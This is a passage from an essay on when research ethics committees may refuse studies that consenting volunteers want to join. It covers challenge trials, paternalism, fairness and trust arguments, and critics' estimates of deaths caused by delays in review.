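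This premise is an argument against refusing a study on the grounds that the volunteers must be confused, but a committee can accept that they are competent and still refuse because it thinks the risk is too high.

Edwards and colleagues also hold that research should be no more restricted than other risky activities. They see no reason for committees to set stricter limits than the law already does on what people may do to themselves with others' help, such as its ban on a living person donating their heart, even to a close relative. They accept that a series of terrible deaths in research could harm the public interest, but doubt that a committee can predict how many deaths the public would tolerate.

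They also question where committees get their authority. A government that restricts people's choices has some mandate from voters, whereas most people have never heard of ethics committees and nobody elects their members. The authors suggest that this authority might rest on the public's wishes, but the public may want stricter review than they do. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* describes surveys of experts and British citizens about trials that deliberately infect volunteers. At every level of risk, the public was less willing than the experts to let people take part.

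### What would be left for committees to do

On this view, committees would still check that the information given to volunteers is complete and written in language they understand, and that nobody has threatened them. They would also protect people who cannot decide for themselves, such as young children or adults with severe dementia. The liver board could insist that the consent form mention bleeding on the first page, but it could not refuse the biopsy.

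Edwards and colleagues apply this even to risks that a committee considers unnecessary. They would let the committee raise the matter with the researcher, refer it to the health authority, and require the information sheet to mention the disagreement, but not stop the researcher from inviting people to join. This is the least attractive part of their position. Patients would read that the committee thought an extra scan pointless, for example, and then decide whether to have it. A patient who volunteers in order to help others has no reason to want a scan that helps nobody, so removing it would not override that patient's values. Edwards and colleagues could have allowed committees to remove useless risks without giving up their main claim.

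They oppose paternalism with one exception. They say a committee should arguably be able to stop a study if its payments exploit poor people, but they worry about how committee members would identify exploitation and want such decisions closely monitored. Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Role of Research Ethics Committees in Making Decisions About Risk*, explain why critics focus on this exception. If money can undermine the claim that competent people are the best judges of their own interests, so might illness, fear or excessive optimism about research.

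One way to avoid that objection is to drop the exception. *Payment in challenge studies* argues that paying volunteers is not coercion, because a coercive proposal threatens to make someone worse off and leaves them no reasonable alternative, whereas a person can decline an offer of money and be no worse off. Dropping the exception would make the consent view more consistent, but it would also mean that a committee could not object to a company offering poor people a year's wages for a very dangerous test, as long as they understood the test.

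### Dangerous jobs and sports

A state that lets adults climb mountains and join the army seems to need a special reason to keep them out of a risky trial. *Assessing Risk Thresholds* cites an annual death rate of 37.6 per 100,000 among military personnel. The liver biopsy's 1 in 10,000 chance of death is about a quarter of that. But such comparisons depend on the period chosen, as with mountain rescue. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 95, roughly 100 times the biopsy's risk. The chance of dying on one ordinary car journey is no more than about 1 in 300,000, so the biopsy is at least about 30 times as risky.

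Sports are also a weak comparison because, as Segal and Wendler point out, skydivers and rock climbers often find great meaning in the activity itself and may have no safer substitute for it. Few people want a liver biopsy for its own sake, and a research participant has less control than a climber because someone else inserts the needle.

Firefighting and military service are closer to research because people take the risk partly to help others. But employers cannot impose whatever risks workers will accept. A roofer who is willing to work without a harness cannot release the employer from safety rules, and those rules apply before anyone falls. Treating research like other dangerous work would therefore still allow restrictions on studies with willing volunteers.

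### Caution without a fixed limit

In *Limits to research risks*, Franklin Miller (who helped devise the net risks test) and Joffe agree with Edwards and colleagues that no maximum risk for consenting adults can be set in advance. They see no way to fix an acceptable chance of death without knowing what a particular study might achieve. But they would keep the committee's power to refuse a study.

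The Nuremberg Code tried to set a limit by forbidding experiments that were expected to cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps when the doctors also experimented on themselves. The exception alluded to Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments in Cuba around 1900. Reed's team exposed volunteers to mosquitoes that might carry the disease and injected some with blood from patients. Yellow fever killed an estimated 10 to 60 per cent of those who caught it, and doctors had no treatment beyond supportive care. Several of the 33 volunteers fell ill, and one of the researchers, who was experimenting on himself, died. Miller and Joffe think a committee might reasonably accept comparable risks today in a public health emergency.

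Miller and Joffe are much more cautious about ordinary research, and explain why with a thought experiment. Healthy people offer a kidney each to scientists who are studying how to keep organs usable outside the body and will throw the kidneys away afterwards. The operation would be as safe as the one surgeons already perform on healthy people who donate a kidney for transplant. But a transplanted kidney will very probably help a particular patient, whereas one laboratory experiment may help nobody, so they doubt that any such experiment could justify the operation.

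Edwards and colleagues could reply that the scientists should explain this uncertainty and let the volunteers decide, which would respect their willingness to take the risk. But few volunteers can check what researchers tell them about a study's promise. A committee with scientific members can at least ask whether the experiment is likely to lead anywhere. Miller and Joffe accept that a committee may get the answer wrong, and so expose participants to too much risk or block research that would have helped many people.

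The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which publishes international guidelines for health research, holds that some risks are unjustifiable even if the study has great social value and competent adults would accept them.

### Infecting healthy volunteers

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease, often to test a vaccine without waiting for natural infections. The volunteers usually get no medical benefit, and the researchers intend to make at least some of them ill. If consent can justify imposing serious risks, it should justify them in these trials.

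Human infection challenge trials have a good safety record. A review cited in *Assessing Risk Thresholds* covered 276 of them, conducted between 1980 and 2021 with more than 15,000 participants, and found 24 serious adverse events and no deaths or permanent damage. But a small risk of death could have gone unnoticed. If each participant had faced a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying, there would still have been about a 5 per cent chance of no deaths. *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* adds that later complications may be under-reported and that many trials are quite likely to cause severe symptoms for a short time. Ethics committees had also approved these trials, so the record doesn't show how safe they would be if consent were the only requirement.

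During the coronavirus pandemic, 1Day Sooner, a group that campaigns for challenge trials, urged the director of NIH to support such trials in its *US Open Letter* (2020). According to Chain Drug Review, the signatories included 15 Nobel laureates, more than a hundred other prominent figures and over two thousand people who had offered to be infected. They argued that if challenge trials could safely and effectively speed up a vaccine, there was "a formidable presumption in favor of their use". Their claim is more modest than that of Edwards and colleagues. The signatories made safety a condition and put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to stop the trials.

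Opponents doubted both the benefits and the estimates of risk. Two days later, AVAC complained in its *Statement on Human Challenge Studies for COVID-19 Vaccine Development* (2020) that only three short paragraphs of the letter dealt with how the trials might accelerate a vaccine. A critic quoted by National Geographic argued that nobody could be confident about the balance of risks and benefits without being confident about the risks.

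The estimates varied widely. Some early critics used a 0.03 per cent chance of death and a 1.1 per cent chance of hospital treatment. In 2021, 1Day Sooner put the risk of death at about 1 in 10,000, or a third of the risk from donating a kidney. Steel's figure of 0.0025 per cent is a quarter of 1Day Sooner's estimate and a twelfth of the critics'. The estimates differ partly because the higher ones reflected ordinary infections, whereas researchers running a trial could screen volunteers and monitor them closely. People can consent to a risk whose size is uncertain, but someone has to make sure they know how uncertain it is.

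In February 2021, a specially convened British ethics committee approved the world's first coronavirus challenge trial. FDAnews' *UK to Start World's First COVID-19 Human Challenge Trial* reported that researchers planned to expose up to 90 healthy adults aged 18 to 30 to the virus. They wanted to find the smallest dose that would cause infection. The University of Portsmouth (2021), where one of the committee's members worked, noted that people of this age were at the lowest risk of harm.

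The Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 human infection challenge vaccine studies* describes the British regulator's view that the committee's job was to ensure that researchers minimised the risks where possible, and that participants could then make a free and informed choice about the rest. This is close to the division of labour that Edwards and colleagues wanted, except that the committee deals with avoidable risks before anyone is asked to volunteer.

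The committee's account, *UK Research Ethics Committee's review of the global first SARS-CoV-2 human infection challenge studies*, recommends that future committees also consider alternative research designs. A committee is useful here because volunteers normally see only the study that researchers offer them. But Ellis, Davies and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *The review of the global first SARS COV 2 Human Infection Challenge* that the review took time despite their preparation and could have hindered a rapid response to the pandemic. They hoped to review later studies faster. Neither account can show how the volunteers would have fared without a committee.

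British committees still approve infection trials. Imperial College London's *ethical and safety considerations* reports that one study received approval on 7 July 2026 and that its researchers take steps to ensure volunteers understand the very detailed information they receive.

An earlier proposal to infect volunteers with Zika raised a problem that their consent could not solve. Zika can spread through sex and cause severe birth defects, so an infected participant might harm someone who had not agreed to the risk. *When could human challenge trials be deployed to combat emerging infectious diseases?* reports that an ethics panel worried about this risk and about the trial's uncertain value when many other Zika studies were under way. Within a year, natural outbreaks had declined so much that an ordinary vaccine trial would have been extremely difficult, which strengthened the case for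 deliberate infection. Mill's principle would allow a committee to protect third parties, which it could not do if it only checked consent.

### What a researcher may do to a volunteer

Garrard and Dawson replied to Edwards and colleagues in 2005 with *What is the role of the research ethics committee?* They see the committee as an expert body that weighs different moral considerations and reaches a consensus on whether a study is acceptable. According to *The Ethics of Sham Surgery in Parkinson's Disease*, they argue that a panel assembled for this purpose can understand a trial better than an individual patient can, and therefore has the authority to decide in patients' interests.

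This is a good reason for the liver board to correct a researcher's estimate of the risk of bleeding. It doesn't show that the board knows better than an informed patient how much that risk should matter to the patient. Doctors usually understand an operation better than their patients do, but they still aren't allowed to operate on a competent patient who refuses.

A stronger reply concerns the researcher's own duties. A patient's right to refuse an operation doesn't oblige a surgeon to perform any operation the patient requests. Similarly, a researcher who exposes a volunteer to harm needs a justification, and the volunteer's consent may not be enough. This matters more because the benefits and harms of research often fall on different people. Ross and Athanassoulis note that participants in the earliest drug trials bear the risk without benefiting, while researchers may gain promotion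 and sponsors may make money.

Segal and Wendler have worked out this reply in most detail. They describe consent as a power to release other people from duties they owe us, and argue that the power has limits. For example, a person's consent does not make it permissible for someone else to enslave them, or to play Russian roulette with a gun to their head. One explanation is that people make mistakes, so a power to permit such things would do them far more harm than good. Another is that respecting people means taking their basic interests seriously as well as their wishes. Segal and Wendler imagine a study that gives ten competent adults a 50 per cent chance of death, in return for a 1 in 10,000 chance of slightly improving the treatment of a common illness. The study would be wrong even if enough people had the illness for the total expected benefit to outweigh the five expected deaths.

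That example shows that valid consent is not always enough, but it has little bearing on the studies researchers usually propose. By the same reasoning, Segal and Wendler approve of taking kidney biopsies from consenting adults purely for research, with a risk of death that they put between 0.0125 and 0.3 per cent. Even the critics' early estimate for the coronavirus trial falls within that range. Segal and Wendler also argue that research differs from skydiving because people who want to help others can usually find a safer way to do it. That argument was weaker for a healthy 25-year-old in 2020, who might have had no other way to help end a pandemic.

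The reply also has to explain why a committee may enforce the researcher's duty. *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* argues that an ethic built on each person's own duties does not emphasise preventing violations by others. A hospital's own board can answer that the hospital would be taking part in the harm and may refuse. A regulator cannot give this answer when it stops a study that the researcher, the hospital and the volunteers all want. It needs another justification, such as doubts about how well volunteers understand the risks, concern for fairness, or the need to keep the public's trust.

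## The view that consent needs an independent check

The most familiar reason for letting a committee refuse studies that volunteers are willing to join is that many volunteers don't understand what they are agreeing to. Other defenders of review appeal to fairness or the need for trust. The reason matters because a committee meant to catch misunderstandings would refuse different studies from one meant to keep research trustworthy.

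### How much participants understand

Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, tested a consent form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a stroke-prevention trial with 2,366 participants. They asked 334 American adults to imagine being patients considering the trial. Each adult received, at random, the original form, a version in plainer language with tables of risks, or a short summary adapted from an FDA template, then answered 14 questions without looking back at the form.

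| | Original form | Plainer form | Short summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood random assignment | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Fewer than a third of those who read the original form could name the drug's most common risk, yet 93 per cent felt well informed. People who wrongly think they understand a study have little reason to ask questions about it. The scores may exaggerate the problem because the readers had no real decision to make, could not talk to research staff and had to answer from memory.

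Research participants don't always understand what they have consented to. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, combined 103 studies and estimated that about three-quarters of trial participants understood the nature of their study and knew they could withdraw. But in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia, described in *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas*, only 26 per cent of participants knew that the survey was research, and 27 per cent knew that they could withdraw.

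People may also know the facts without being able to use them. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants answered about 90 per cent of the factual questions correctly, whether they had watched a video or read a form. Only about 35 per cent of participants correctly answered a question that required an inference. This result comes from one question in one study, but patients mostly rely on inferences when they decide whether a risk is worth taking.

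### Protecting people who have misunderstood

Soft paternalism means interfering with a choice because it may not be informed or voluntary. Mill accepted some interference of this kind, such as pulling someone back from an unsafe bridge they are about to step onto when there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. A patient who agrees to the liver biopsy believing that doctors will use it to choose their treatment is in a similar position.

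A committee justified on these grounds would spend most of its time on consent. It could demand a plainer consent form, or require the researchers to question each patient and exclude anyone who still thought the biopsy was part of their care. It could refuse the biopsy only if the researchers had no practical way to correct this misunderstanding.

The philosopher Alex Rajczi has proposed a test for whether a study's risks and benefits are acceptable. As Ross and Athanassoulis describe it, they are acceptable if competent, informed people who reasoned clearly from their own values would join. A committee could then refuse a study that attracted only confused people. Ross and Athanassoulis object that informed people have different values and would make different choices, which a committee cannot predict. This objection is serious for the liver biopsy, which some well-informed patients would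 accept and others would not. It matters less for a study so dangerous and pointless that hardly anyone who understood it would join.

The obvious objection to refusing studies on soft paternalist grounds is that people who don't understand a study can be given better information. In the stroke experiment, the plainer form more than doubled the share of readers who could name the most common risk, and nobody had to block the trial. The original form also reflects badly on committees, since researchers had used it in an approved trial. Emanuel and colleagues partly blame review boards, which often insist on adding standard passages that are hard to read.

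Defenders of review can reply that some misunderstandings persist even after a good explanation. Nearly a third of the people who read the plainer form still could not name the most common risk. Illness can also distort judgement. Ross and Athanassoulis, who oppose paternalism, acknowledge evidence that sick people tend to overestimate their chances of benefit and underestimate their chances of harm. A clearer form may do little for a patient who understands the odds but feels sure of being one of the lucky ones.

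### One rule for everyone

Miller and Wertheimer (2007), in *Facing Up to Paternalism in Research Ethics*, complain that bioethicists have failed to see how thoroughly paternalistic their field is. They consider the whole structure of review paternalistic in some sense, and think even the way researchers seek consent may be. They still defend review as a form of soft paternalism that applies to groups.

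A committee reviews a protocol before anyone has volunteered, so it cannot know which patients will misunderstand the study. If many will, and there is no practical way to identify them, the committee can protect them only with a rule that covers everyone. That rule will also keep out some people who understand the study and have good reasons to join. Prescription laws similarly restrict a chemist who knows which antibiotic to take. The ban on consent forms that waive the right to sue for negligence also covers a lawyer who joins a trial and might be able to judge such a waiver, because most patients could not.

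The strength of this argument depends on how many people misunderstand and how much each side stands to lose. Suppose that a proportion *p* of the patients who are willing to have the biopsy would refuse it if they understood it. Let *h* be the average harm to each of them from having it, and *b* the average loss to each of the other patients if the committee forbids it. Leaving aside the value of the research to future patients, a ban does these patients more good than harm if:

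p × h > (1 − p) × b

As a rough illustration, we can count everyone in the stroke experiment who could not name the most common risk as someone who would refuse if they understood. With the original form, *p* is then 0.69, and a ban is worthwhile if *h* is more than about 0.45 times *b*. With the plainer form, *p* falls to 0.32, and *h* must be more than about 2.1 times *b*. Both values of *p* are surely too high, because many people who forget a risk would accept it if reminded. Still, every improvement in the consent process weakens the case for a ban, so a committee that relies on this argument should try to improve the form before it considers refusing the study.

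Under the group argument, a committee could refuse a study whose risks were serious and easy to misjudge, even if some patients could judge them well. But Wertheimer warned that rules can go wrong by forbidding valuable transactions as well as by allowing harmful ones, according to *Rethinking the Ethics of Clinical Research*, a review of his later book on the subject published in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

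Opponents can argue that screening is practical. The liver trial has only 100 patients, and its doctors will examine each one anyway, so a conversation to check their understanding would add little to the cost. Edwards and colleagues suggested something similar for especially dangerous studies. Steel also stresses choosing the right participants. *Assessing Risk Thresholds in Controlled Human Infection Models (CHIM)* quotes Steel's view that even a study with a very unfavourable balance of risks can treat people acceptably if its goals and selection of participants are sensitive enough to their values.

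One reply is that a short test mostly shows whether patients remember facts, and that the researchers who would give it need patients to pass. An independent tester would remove this conflict of interest but might be too expensive for a vaccine trial with 30,000 participants. Miller and Wertheimer's argument is therefore stronger for very large studies than for small ones like the liver trial.

### Fairness to people who decide badly

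A patient may know the exact chance of serious bleeding and still decide badly, perhaps because they always assume that accidents happen to other people. No consent form will fix this, and soft paternalism gives a committee no reason to intervene. Jansen and Wall (2009) argue in *Paternalism and fairness in clinical research* that a committee may sometimes intervene anyway. They accept that this is paternalistic but consider it legitimate.

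Jansen and Wall first argue that nobody has a basic right to take part in research, so restricting who can join a trial is less serious than restricting religious worship, for example. They then appeal to distributive fairness, which concerns how a policy's benefits and burdens are shared among people. If everyone may join any study, good decision-makers gain some useful options, while poor decision-makers suffer more of the harm. A limit on risk takes some of those options away from good decision-makers and protects people who would otherwise do worse. In a later paper, *Reconsidering paternalism in clinical research*, Jansen and Wall describe this position as hard paternalism based on fairness.

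A committee that accepted this argument could refuse a study with a poor balance of risks and benefits even if every volunteer passed a test of understanding. It is less clear how poor the balance would have to be. In *Hard Paternalism, Fairness and Clinical Research*, Edwards and Wilson (2012) interpret Jansen and Wall as calling for a ban on non-therapeutic research that carries more than minimal risk. Such a ban would have stopped Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments and would stop the liver biopsy. Jansen and Wall said in 2009 that they were not defending any particular set of restrictions. Their position is therefore less extreme than the ban, but it gives a committee no way to tell which studies to refuse.

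The main objection concerns people who volunteer in order to help others, such as the patient whose brother died of liver disease. Their choice looks imprudent only if a committee considers nothing but their health, and it seems insulting to restrict them because other people make foolish choices. In a later paper, Jansen and Wall consider altruists, the risk of insult and the needs of early drug trials, and conclude that none of these defeats the presumption in favour of a limit. Their case is stronger because a limit for everyone doesn't single out anybody as a poor decision-maker.

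People with untreated liver disease also have a claim to fairness. They too are badly off, usually through no fault of their own, and they lose if a committee blocks research that might have helped them. A fair committee would have to weigh their claims against those of volunteers who might choose badly. This seems to count against a general ban on research above minimal risk and in favour of a risk limit that rises with the study's value.

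### Review as a basis for trust

In *For the Common Good*, the philosopher Alex John London (2022) bases his justification for review on the incentives people face when they depend on strangers to make research work. This justification doesn't assume that anyone is incompetent or that any researcher is wicked. London thinks critics and defenders of review are both focused on the wrong problem when they argue about whether individual volunteers can protect their own interests.

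London borrows one part of the argument from the economics of used cars. Dealers know which cars are bad, or "lemons", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell for much the same price. Bad cars cost dealers less, so dealers who sell them make more money and crowd out the honest ones. Eventually buyers stop trusting the market and stay away.

Without review, something similar could happen in research. A careful study takes more time and money than a careless one, but volunteers can rarely tell them apart. Even afterwards, a person who took a needless risk and came to no harm will probably never know. Careless studies would become more common, and sensible people would become reluctant to join any study. To prevent this, a committee can examine the protocol, the animal evidence and the physician's record once for all the patients in the liver trial, who would otherwise each have to do it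 themselves.

In the other part of the argument, London compares public trust in research to a common pasture. Each herder gains by adding another animal, but together they ruin the pasture. Similarly, a researcher who cuts corners may publish sooner and win promotion, but every researcher shares the loss of trust if a participant dies. Without review, the public also learns about dangerous studies mainly when they go wrong, and cannot easily tell whether the researcher was reckless or unlucky.

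London's example is a 2006 trial of a drug called TGN 1412, in which six volunteers had life-threatening reactions to a dose that was supposed to be too small to have a clinical effect. Even a critic of the growth of ethics review conceded that prior approval had limited the damage to public confidence, because the investigators had not been "judge and jury in their own cause". Approval did not protect the six volunteers, but it gave other people some reason to believe that the risk had not been one researcher's decision alone.

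On this account, a committee can do some good even if it isn't especially perceptive. Researchers don't know which faults it will notice, but they know that a rejection would set back their study, so they have a reason to correct the faults before they submit the protocol. This is a prediction from incentives, and it would take empirical evidence to show whether committees make research safer.

London would have committees apply three limits:

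- **No unnecessary risk.** The Common Rule already requires this.
- **No substandard care.** If a participant's basic interests are under threat, for example from a serious disease, their care must be at least as good as what a reasonable minority of experts would recommend.
- **No more risk than in comparable public service.** Any remaining risk to basic interests that brings the participant no benefit must be no greater than society accepts in similar activities, such as volunteer firefighting.

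A trial of a baldness cure could therefore leave some participants untreated, because baldness doesn't threaten anyone's basic interests, but a trial for serious liver disease could not if every expert agreed that the patients needed treatment. The biopsy would be acceptable only if the researchers needed it and its risks were no worse than those that firefighters or paramedics routinely face. London adds that the most dangerous rescues may be the wrong comparison, because research participants rely on experts whose interests may differ from their own. The limit on risk should also be lower for early research, whose benefits are more remote.

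Segal and Wendler think that public trust is a poor basis for limits on risk. If a very dangerous study is wrong only because it might upset the public, researchers could make it acceptable by running it in secret, or during a war when nobody was paying attention. London can reply that review should give people good reason to trust research, and that a secret abuse takes away that reason even if nobody discovers it. But this reply assumes that the study is abusive, which someone who opposes limits on risk would deny.

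London's three limits are meant to define what makes a study abusive. Segal and Wendler find the comparison with other activities incomplete because it doesn't explain why the risks of firefighting are acceptable. London makes a stronger case for having somebody check studies than for how much risk they should allow.

Someone who thinks consent is enough could accept the used-car argument and still deny committees a veto. A committee could publish a rating for each study, much as a mechanic can inspect a car for a buyer, and leave people free to join badly rated studies. The best answer, from the pasture argument, is that a death in a badly rated study could still make people afraid of research in general, including people who had paid attention to the ratings.

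London can also say that the veto is not paternalistic, because willing volunteers are not the only people with something to lose. After a serious injury, a sponsor may abandon a promising drug, and researchers may struggle to recruit for later trials. A committee that refuses a study for these reasons is protecting other people, which Mill's principle allows. *Paternalism and Utilitarianism in Research with Human Participants* (2012) also counts the effects on sponsors, institutions and public opinion, but uses them to defend rules that it calls paternalistic. The disagreement is partly about the label, but it matters in practice because a committee that follows London has no reason to tell the refused volunteers that they were choosing badly.

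### Helping people to choose well

Ross and Athanassoulis reject the idea that a committee should be either a "guardian of the consent process" or a "paternalistic minimiser of risk". Like Edwards and colleagues, they hold that the right choice differs from person to person, so a committee cannot make it for everybody. Their example is a trial of an eczema treatment that will probably bring lasting relief but slightly increases the risk of skin cancer.

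Committee members may also be bad at imagining what an illness is like. Ross and Athanassoulis cite research on tinnitus, a persistent noise in the ears. People without the condition rank it among the least serious harms, while sufferers describe it as torture. They add that members have biases and ambitions and may be hurrying through many applications, whereas a patient can take time over a single study. Garrard and Dawson, among others, claim that group deliberation corrects for these weaknesses, but Ross and Athanassoulis are unconvinced.

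Ross and Athanassoulis base their alternative on Aristotle's ethics, in which people live well by acting on good character and sound judgement. Deciding to risk one's health for others can be an important part of such a life, so a committee that takes the decision away harms the volunteer. They would have committees create conditions in which researchers and participants can choose well. Committees would keep out influences that disrupt good judgement, check that researchers have the moral skill to deal with uncertainty, and perhaps encourage training that develops it. They would also oversee recruitment to make sure participants have enough practical wisdom, meaning the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and give it proper weight.

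Ross and Athanassoulis give the example of a patient who refuses to read anything about the eczema trial and says "whatever happens, happens". They consider her a poor candidate even if she would come to no harm. Most committees would agree, if only because she hasn't given informed consent. But under the proposal, committees could also judge the character of people who have read everything, which could be more intrusive than refusing a biopsy. Members who are no wiser than anyone else seem unlikely to do this well. Ross and Athanassoulis answer that committees should consist of practically wise people, and they admit that such an ambitious role makes sense only as part of a wider effort to develop the virtues of the medical profession.

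Their criticism of paternalism is more convincing than their alternative. But the criticism barely weakens London's argument, because London doesn't claim that a committee knows what is best for a participant.

### If a participant understood everything

Suppose a liver specialist who has the disease volunteers for the liver trial. She has studied the protocol and the evidence, understands both better than anyone on the committee, and wants to have the biopsy. The table shows which justifications for review would still apply to her. It splits London's argument into two parts and includes Segal and Wendler's view that some risks are too great for consent to permit.

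| Justification | Does it still apply to the specialist? | Must the committee understand more than participants do? |
|---|---|---|
| Soft paternalism | No | Yes, about the study |
| Miller and Wertheimer's group rule | Yes, if many other volunteers misunderstand and screening is impractical | More than most of them, but not more than the specialist |
| Jansen and Wall's fairness argument | Yes, if other volunteers would decide badly | Yes, about which choices are imprudent |
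| London on careless studies crowding out good ones | No, she can judge the study herself | No, but it must check what most participants have no time or training to check |
| London on the loss of shared trust | Yes | No, but it must be independent and able to recognise a bad study |
| Segal and Wendler's limits on consent | Yes, because they hold that everyone has the same power to consent | No, but it must judge when a risk is too great |

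If every volunteer were as well informed as the specialist, the group rule would also lose its purpose, because there would be no misunderstanding to guard against. The fairness argument would apply only if some of them still made imprudent choices. The argument from shared trust would apply even if none did, because a study that is sensible for a volunteer to join can still damage research for everyone else.

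Jansen and Wall's argument places the heaviest demands on a committee, because its members would need to judge what is prudent for people they have never met. Ross and Athanassoulis's criticism is strongest on this point. On London's account, the committee needs a different kind of advantage. It sees the protocol before anyone is at risk, has no stake in the results, and can stop the study for everyone. It could therefore have good reason to refuse a study that the specialist understands better than its members do. But they would have to understand enough to spot a reckless protocol at least some of the time, because researchers would have no reason to fear a committee they could always fool.

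## The view that ethics review costs more than it protects

London assumes that keeping research trustworthy justifies the burdens of review. Some critics who have examined those burdens disagree. They can accept that researchers have abused people and that participants misunderstand trials. They object that review delays, weakens and stops useful studies, and that its defenders have never shown that it prevents enough harm to make up for this.

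### Permission for every study

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, makes the broadest case in *The Censor's Hand* (2015). He calls ethics review "event licensing" because researchers need permission for every study. A surgeon, by comparison, needs a licence to practise but not a permit for each operation, and a court can punish negligence afterwards. Schneider thinks event licensing is a bad way to regulate an activity that rarely hurts anyone, because boards must screen many harmless protocols to find a dangerous one. They also apply vague standards, such as "reasonable" risk, and nobody can overrule a refusal.

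The comparison with surgery is imperfect because a surgeon operates to help the patient, while a researcher may take a biopsy to help other people. Punishing a researcher afterwards also does little for a volunteer who has died. Schneider's objection is therefore much stronger for a questionnaire than for a first test of gene therapy.

In *Ethical Imperialism* (2010), the historian Zachary Schrag describes how officials wrote rules with medical experiments in mind and then applied them to interviews, surveys and observation, with little evidence that these methods were hurting people and little advice from the scholars who used them. The rules often suit such research badly. A board may want to see an interviewer's questions in advance, but a good interviewer's next question depends on the last answer. A sociologist who interviews corrupt officials may hope to expose them, which a board trained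 on drug trials would count as a risk to participants.

In a 2006 report, the American Association of University Professors recommended that boards stop reviewing research on autonomous adults that consists only of surveys, interviews or observation in public places. Hyman, a professor of law and medicine who served on the committee behind the report, described his own proposals as modest. The 2017 revision of the Common Rule made a narrower change, excluding oral history, journalism, biography and historical scholarship that focus on particular individuals. The rule still covers an anthropologist who interviews fifty villagers to reach a general conclusion about village life, though the study may be exempt.

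Philip Hamburger, a law professor at Columbia University, considers the system unconstitutional. In "The New Censorship" (2004), he compares review boards to the licensers who decided what English printers could publish in the seventeenth century. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak, because it silences them before anyone can judge what they had to say. If asking a stranger questions and publishing the answers is speech, then requiring a board to approve the questions is a prior restraint.

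This argument barely applies to the liver trial, because inserting a needle isn't speech. Defenders of review can also point out that the Common Rule is a condition of federal funding, which a researcher may decline. That reply is less convincing when a university applies the same rules to interviews that have no federal funding.

### Blame for harm but not for delay

Schneider often writes with Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer whose book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) attacks how boards handle medical research. Both think boards have an incentive to be too cautious. If the liver board approves the trial and a patient bleeds to death, reporters will ask who allowed it and lawyers will request the board's minutes. If the board delays the trial for months and the drug turns out to save lives, some patients will have died waiting, but no one will connect their deaths with the board.

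Some invented figures show how far this could distort a decision. Suppose three more months of scrutiny would cut the expected number of deaths in the liver trial from 0.01 to 0.005, and the drug has a 1 in 10 chance of working, in which case it would save 200 lives a year. The delay would save an expected 0.005 lives among participants and lose an expected 0.1 × 200 × 0.25 = 5 lives among other patients, but a board that worried only about blame would still choose it.

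Regulators have given boards reason to worry. When the Office for Human Research Protections shut down research at Johns Hopkins in 2001, it stopped many studies unrelated to the volunteer's death. A few years later, a Johns Hopkins team helped intensive care units in Michigan adopt a simple checklist for preventing infections from catheters, and infections fell sharply. But the office found in 2007 that the university had wrongly treated the project as exempt from review, and data collection stopped until the office relented in early 2008.

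The blog Astral Codex Ten, in its review of Whitney's book, stresses that Whitney blames the lawyers, regulators, politicians, reporters and hospital administrators around board members, rather than the members themselves. On this view, more sensible members would make little difference. City Journal's *Unblocking Medical Breakthroughs* similarly complains that the official reforms of 2011 to 2018 left boards focused on risk rather than benefit and gave researchers no way to appeal. Whitney wants Congress to step in.

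Some of this caution is rational. If London is right about shared trust, a board that takes scandal seriously may be protecting research as well as itself. Boards also face pressure to be less cautious, since a hospital wants its researchers to win grants and a commercial board's customers dislike waiting.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands by blocking life-saving studies. The comparison is with the looser review that came before, so it would not justify abolishing boards even if both figures were right. The first figure is also very hard to check, because when a board makes a researcher lower a dose, nobody learns who would have died at the higher one. Defenders rightly say that harm prevented this way is invisible, but so are the deaths caused by delay, which critics have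 at least tried to estimate.

### Estimating the lives lost

In 2011 Whitney and Schneider published a method for estimating how many people die because ethics review slows research. They wrote, as BioEdge quotes them, that "regulation that does more harm than good is itself unethical". The basic calculation is:

deaths from delay = deaths the treatment prevents each year × years of delay caused by review

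Critics often illustrate this view with ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 13.2 per cent of the patients who received neither drug had died of heart attacks or related causes, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who received both. Together, the drugs prevented about 52 deaths per 1,000 patients treated. A more cumbersome consent process in American hospitals slowed recruitment, and City Journal reports estimates that the delay caused between 3,600 and 10,000 additional deaths.

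It doesn't take extreme assumptions to arrive at a figure in that range. Suppose that 250,000 patients a year would have received both drugs once the results were known, and that the trial finished six months late:

- deaths prevented each year: 250,000 × 0.052 = 13,000
- deaths from the delay: 13,000 × 0.5 = 6,500

ISIS-2 was exceptional, however, because it tested cheap drugs for a very common emergency and they worked. Critics who choose it because its benefits were so large are selecting their evidence, as Beecher did. If only one trial in ten had a result like this and the rest saved nobody, a six-month delay would lead to an average of 650 deaths per trial. That would still be an enormous loss, and a board can't tell in advance which trial will succeed.

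The most important assumption behind this view is that each day of review delays the benefit to patients. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, a 2015 article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, examines how much the length of review matters to the argument. In New South Wales in 2012, review took 77 days on average. The application spent 45 of those days with the committee and 32 with the researchers, who were presumably making changes the committee had asked for.

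For a treatment that saves 13,000 lives a year, a 77-day delay would lead to about 2,700 deaths. If the committee is responsible only for the 45 days it held the application, its delay accounts for about 1,600 of them. But if the hospital needs 60 days to negotiate a contract while the committee is working, the review causes no additional deaths, because the trial would have to wait for the contract anyway.

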